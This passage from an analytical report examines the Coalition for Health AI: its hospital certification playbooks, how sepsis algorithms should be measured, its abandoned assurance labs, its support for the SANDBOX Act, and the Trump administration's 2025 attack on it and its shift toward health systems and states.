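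CHAI nevertheless wrote the playbooks that hospitals can follow to earn the certificate, and Anderson called the two "tightly aligned". Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network that July. The playbooks also cover the oversight of outside vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), so a hospital that follows them will probably ask its suppliers for more evidence. A startup that wants the hospital's business will have to provide it. This is ordinary pressure from a customer and may well make patients safer, but it makes the standards less voluntary for the startup than for the hospital.

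### How accurate is accurate enough?

At a Newsweek conference in New York in the autumn of 2026, Anderson asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm that a state was testing. "What about 80 percent? What about 70 percent?" he said. "We don't know the answer to these questions." Tanner (2026) presented these as questions regulators face as AI takes on more of clinicians' work, in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

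Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a program is useful. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A program that never raises an alert is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate but useless. The hospital needs to know what share of sepsis cases the program catches and how many of its alerts are false. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises both.

CHAI can help with the measurement. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools includes a risk ratio, the rate of an outcome among patients exposed to the model divided by the rate among patients who are not. If 8% of patients died with the alert in use and 10% died without it, the ratio would be 0.8. If the two groups were otherwise alike, that would be much better evidence of benefit than an accuracy score.

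Choosing a minimum level of performance requires someone to decide how many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis, and vendors, hospitals and patients have different stakes in the answer. CHAI planned for its sepsis working group to develop benchmarks as well as metrics by early 2025. Anderson's remark more than a year later suggests that the field still had no agreed minimum. Even if CHAI's members agreed on one, they could not impose it on a company that disagreed. The FDA, which regards sepsis alarms as devices, could refuse to authorise one that performed too poorly.

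Anderson told the same audience that he hoped for an "overarching set of frameworks and regulatory guidance" from the federal government. In December he told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that its tools work, rather than policy. CHAI's metrics could help produce that proof, but a regulator, accreditor or buyer would still have to decide how much to require.

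## How CHAI's message changed under the Trump administration

When Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Anderson was presenting CHAI as an organization that worked with federal agencies and would soon open laboratories to test medical AI. Two years later he presented it as a clinician-founded group that helped health systems and states. The new administration publicly turned against CHAI in October 2025, but Anderson's message had partly changed before then.

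### The first meetings

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare in February 2026 that CHAI had met with Trump's transition team within days of the election, and with several HHS agencies in the new administration's first months. He said the administration had asked for the meetings, and he called them "a great set of conversations". In July 2025 he attended the White House launch of the AI Action Plan, Trump's programme for speeding up AI development.

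According to *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), a profile written during the transition, Anderson was trying to convince Trump that the health AI industry should oversee itself. He called the gaps in regulation "a wonderful opportunity for industry to lead a bottoms-up effort". In November 2024 he promoted his plan on Capitol Hill to an audience that included Eric Hargan, deputy secretary of HHS in Trump's first term, and Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank close to the president-elect. He also met Jay Obernolte, a House Republican who had written to Biden officials three times to warn that assurance labs could put startups at a disadvantage.

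Coleman thought the FDA should play the main role, although self-regulation might have appealed to a government that wanted fewer rules. Coleman warned that many institutions qualified to evaluate medical AI also developed it. Anderson suggested that CHAI might bar a lab from evaluating any model it could profit from.

Anderson said at the time that CHAI did not lobby. In 2025 it hired Susan Zook, a former health aide to the Republican senator Mike Crapo, to lobby officials, according to a Politico report that Gizmodo cited. Anderson told Gizmodo that CHAI met regularly with Crapo and three other Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas.

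### The labs end without an announcement

During the transition, CHAI was certifying seven labs, at Mayo Clinic Platform, UMass Memorial Medical Center and five startups, and expected to certify the first early in 2025. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the start of Trump's second term. He recalled talking to an unnamed hospital that he called one of the best resourced in the country. It was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. After similar conversations with other providers, CHAI decided to help hospitals manage the AI they already had rather than test products before hospitals bought them.

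CHAI did not announce the decision for about six months. In late May 2025 it certified its first testing partnership, the heart failure project with BeeKeeper AI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* noted that CHAI had stopped using the term "quality assurance lab". Anderson treated this as a change of name. On June 3 he told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead", contradicting a newsletter from the health news site STAT.

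He had a point, since BeeKeeper AI was offering roughly what a single lab would have. But CHAI had promised in 2024 to make the labs' report cards public, and a spokesperson now said that vendors could decide whether to publish their results. No models were waiting to be tested. In early June, CHAI announced more "assurance resource providers", its new name for firms it had vetted. They mostly sold hospitals software for managing AI, which is useful but does not give a buyer an independent verdict on a product.

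Anderson also said many of these providers were companies CHAI had been talking to about the labs in October 2024. Three of them told Fierce Healthcare they had joined or begun formally working with CHAI later, between February and spring 2025, though at least one had probably been in contact before then. Fierce Healthcare could not establish whether the 32 companies that had expressed interest in the labs heard that the plan had changed.

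By February 2026 Anderson accepted that CHAI had misjudged what its members wanted. Fierce Healthcare summarized his view with the word "misstep". He said CHAI had started from a "hypothesis" that doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but "it was the post-deployment monitoring" that interested them. This reasonably explains why CHAI dropped the labs, but not why he told members in June that the labs were alive.

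### Support for the SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would set up a federal regulatory sandbox for testing AI products under supervision. A company could ask to suspend particular federal rules for two years, with renewals for up to a decade. It would have to explain why the product's benefits outweighed its risks, and disclose that the product was experimental and had a waiver. *Testing the Future of AI*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt, points out that the waivers could cover the FDA's approval requirements.

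Anderson endorsed the bill that month in an article for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes* quotes him calling it "a major step forward". He argued that developers would test their products under clear conditions, "with accountability for safety and risk", and that startups would benefit most.

Others in the field doubted that a waiver of federal rules would help much. Randi Seigel, a partner at Manatt Health, said it would not address the growing number of state AI laws, which small companies struggle to follow, although it could make testing cheaper for products that the FDA regulates or might regulate. Troy Bannister, who runs a compliance startup, estimated that more than 90% of startups already present their products as decision support outside the FDA's reach, so a waiver would do little for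 them.

Mark Sendak, co-founder of Vega Health, raised an objection that bears more directly on Anderson's argument about trust. At Duke, Sendak had helped to deploy COVID-19 tests in schools, and found educators sceptical because the tests had come through regulatory exceptions. He expected hospitals to be similarly wary of AI tools that had been excused from the rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later criticised the bill on broader grounds in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which calls it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.

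The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for Cruz's bill, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction. In 2024, Anderson had put government regulation at the top of his three layers of oversight. He was now endorsing a bill to suspend parts of it, a few weeks before HHS attacked him for wanting too much regulation.

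### The break in October 2025

The attack began with a Politico story, which KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups* dates to October 1. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, told Politico that the department did not support CHAI. "They don't speak for us," he said, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported. He called CHAI a potential "cartel" that startups might feel they had to join. The same week, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate the performance of medical AI, the problem CHAI had designed its labs to solve.

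O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary followed with their article in the Washington Examiner. They called CHAI's relationship with the Biden administration "a virtual and unethical syndicate" and promised that HHS would not let any private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator or policymaker". On October 8 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the article in a post on X, writing that "we must not let" CHAI "build a regulatory cartel".

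Some of the article's claims are accurate. Large technology companies and hospital systems helped build and fund CHAI, and two Biden officials sat on its board in 2024 while the government was considering outside audits of medical AI. O'Neill and Makary did not mention that the officials could not vote or that they had left 15 months earlier.

The evidence does not support the central charge, that HHS gave CHAI "the power to regulate", and O'Neill contradicted it when he told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. He and Makary also wrote that CHAI was "designated as a top candidate" to audit AI developers, but they cited no document. HHS gave CHAI no such role in its January 2025 plan, and Micky Tripathi did not endorse CHAI when he spoke in favour of assurance labs in September 2024.

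O'Neill and Makary's promise not to "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" had slightly more basis, since Anderson had sought money for AI evaluation tools from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds medical research. But by October 2025, CHAI had given up the labs. They may not have known this, because Anderson had publicly denied it in June and Becker's Hospital Review was still crediting CHAI with two certified labs.

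Anderson replied in a letter to members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role". According to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review, he also wrote that CHAI's strategy aligned with the AI Action Plan, Trump's executive order on removing barriers to AI and the intent of the SANDBOX Act. He planned to approach O'Neill's office to understand its concerns. *High-level healthcare AI kerfuffle* (2025), in the industry newsletter HealthExec, said that Anderson had deflected the accusation rather than refuted it. That seems harsh on the question of legal power, since he denied outright that CHAI had any, but fairer on whether startups felt pressure to join.

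His denial was consistent with CHAI's earlier position. In July 2024 its co-founder Michael Pencina told Fierce Healthcare that "we have no interest in pushing a certain regulation". The claim of alignment was new, and partly justified. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he supported the administration's proposals for a system of AI evaluation and for access to more varied data, and O'Neill said he favoured transparency for buyers of AI. The claim is harder to reconcile with HTI-5, the ONC rule that ends the disclosure requirement CHAI had designed its model card to complement.

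### Amazon and Microsoft leave

Amazon and Microsoft, both founding partners, left CHAI in 2025. Fierce Healthcare attributed both departures to the October article, but Amazon had already left in the summer, according to a Modern Healthcare report summarised in *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* (Moura, 2025).

STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported on October 10 that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration's actions. Microsoft then left, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his CHAI board seat. Microsoft sells to the government and had not yet decided whether to stay when Kennedy posted his message, so the attack may well have influenced it, but that is a guess from the timing.

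Anderson said CHAI lost no healthcare providers. He named four organisations that had joined since the attack, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. CHAI also became more guarded. It invited journalists to a members' meeting in San Diego that November, then withdrew the invitations, saying it wanted a smaller event.

O'Neill softened his language slightly in December. He told a Washington audience that private companies "have a right to team up with each other" but could talk to HHS directly without paying dues to anyone, Fierce Healthcare reported. CHAI's annual dues at the time of the transition ranged from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for larger ones.

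### Two sets of slides

CHAI's presentations show how its description of its federal ties changed. In slides for state legislators from around early 2024, Anderson listed the ten "US Govt Partners", said CHAI's principles aligned with the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and devoted a slide to the assurance labs.

Orr-Ewing, CHAI's policy director, used different slides in January 2026. (The first slide is dated January 2025, but later ones describe events from June 2025.) She claimed "collaboration with federal and state agencies" and named the FDA, ONC and HHS's civil rights office. Her slides omitted the Bill of Rights and the labs, and the principle that Anderson had called "Fairness & Equity" was now "Fairness".

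Of the three agencies Orr-Ewing named, only the FDA and ONC had also been among Anderson's ten partners. Her shorter list does not prove that CHAI had lost the other eight. Anderson told Gizmodo in October 2025 that technical staff from the Medicare agency had worked with CHAI, and that CHAI had recently announced a collaboration with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Orr-Ewing named neither agency. Her list also does not show how much the three agencies were still contributing, three months after the head of one of them had denounced CHAI in print.

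She also described "certify" as one of CHAI's four main activities. About two weeks later, on February 11, a representative of Signal1, one of the assurance resource providers, told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the scheme and had asked the companies to stop calling themselves certified by CHAI immediately. Anderson said CHAI had created a broader "Partner Program" because members wanted a wider range of tools. That may be why CHAI widened the scheme, but it hardly explains why it wanted the companies to drop the word "certified" immediately. CHAI had just told HHS that it was not a regulator, which made the word awkward.

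### Health systems and states in 2026

In the same month, news emerged that O'Neill was leaving HHS in a reorganisation before the midterm elections. CHAI lost its most persistent critic in the department, though Kennedy and Makary had publicly taken the same position. Anderson said O'Neill's article had surprised him, and he praised several other health officials, including Mehmet Oz, who ran the Medicare agency, and Thomas Keane, the head of ONC.

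Federal policy had meanwhile moved further from the policy under which CHAI had grown. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) describes a general shift in priorities from reducing risk under Biden to rapid development and use under Trump. In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot similar to a regulatory sandbox that lets some digital health products start out without meeting all of its usual requirements. The same month, Trump signed an order against state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *Governing Health AI Development and Adoption*.

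That December, HHS also asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The request came from O'Neill's office and ONC, with a deadline of February 23, 2026 (HHS, 2025). The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, responded, and in October it also sent the FDA recommendations on regulating generative AI, after the agency's August discussion paper (AHA, 2026). It is unclear whether CHAI responded to HHS or the FDA, or commented on HTI-5. Its position on HTI-5 would be informative because opposing the rule would have meant defending federal disclosure requirements against an administration Anderson claimed to be aligned with.

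The answers HHS received suggest that hospitals still wanted the kind of help CHAI offers. Arman Sharma, the department's deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that respondents had asked for help with governing AI and working out what makes a good tool, according to Healthcare Dive. They also wanted HHS's agencies to coordinate better.

CHAI was by then putting more of its effort into health systems and public agencies outside Washington. In July it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) described CHAI as a nonprofit "founded by clinicians", close to the wording Anderson had used in February when he explained the rebranding. The description is accurate but leaves out the technology companies that were prominent among CHAI's founding partners.

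Tanner reported that state legislators had introduced more than 280 bills affecting AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. At the Newsweek conference that autumn, Anderson told hospitals to expect "a patchwork set of regulatory frameworks" for the next year or two. He said that if companies had to satisfy 50 sets of rules, they might decide that smaller states were "not worth it". He said CHAI was working with states to make their rules more consistent, and he hoped for an overarching federal framework.

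Anderson saw some risk in state experiments. Utah was testing Doctronic's AI system for helping to renew prescriptions, with a licensed practitioner approving every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it thought renewals required a clinician's reassessment. Anderson considered renewals relatively low-risk, but pointed out that a patient's latest blood tests might show that the dose should change or the drug should be stopped. In December, he and Hughes discussed how state sandboxes might supply the evidence that AI tools work. He had supported Cruz's sandbox mainly as a way to get new products to patients, so his emphasis had moved towards finding out whether patients should be given them.

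### Why the message changed

CHAI abandoned the labs about nine months before the October attack, so the attack cannot explain that decision, but earlier political pressure might. House Republicans had objected to the labs in June and again in November 2024, and Anderson knew that their party was about to control the government. But if he had dropped the labs to please them, he would have had good reason to tell them. Instead, he denied it, and O'Neill went on attacking the plan after CHAI had dropped it.

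Anderson's own explanation, that hospitals wanted something else, fits the timing better because CHAI's members had raised doubts at their October 2024 meeting, before the election. *The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe* reports that some feared certification would make AI products more expensive, and others questioned whether a single test could protect patients when hospitals differ and models get worse over time. Those are good reasons to move from testing before purchase to monitoring afterwards. However, the explanation relies on Anderson's memory of the decisive conversations, and the main hospital is unnamed.

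Politics better explains much of the language. Anderson cited Trump's executive order and Cruz's bill in a letter written within days of the attack, and four months later CHAI told its partners to drop the word "certified". An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that the administration's hostility was a turning point, after which CHAI paid more attention to its members and less to promoting itself. If the executive is right, the attack pushed CHAI further in a direction it had already chosen.

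CHAI and Anderson both changed their positions in substance. CHAI gave up independent testing with public results, which had been its main promise to hospitals and patients, and Anderson came out in favour of suspending federal rules. Anderson would probably say that his position never changed, and he would be right on one point, since he maintained before and after the attack that CHAI's work was voluntary and that government made the rules. He was already offering Republicans an industry-led system in November 2024, so he did not invent that argument to placate O'Neill.
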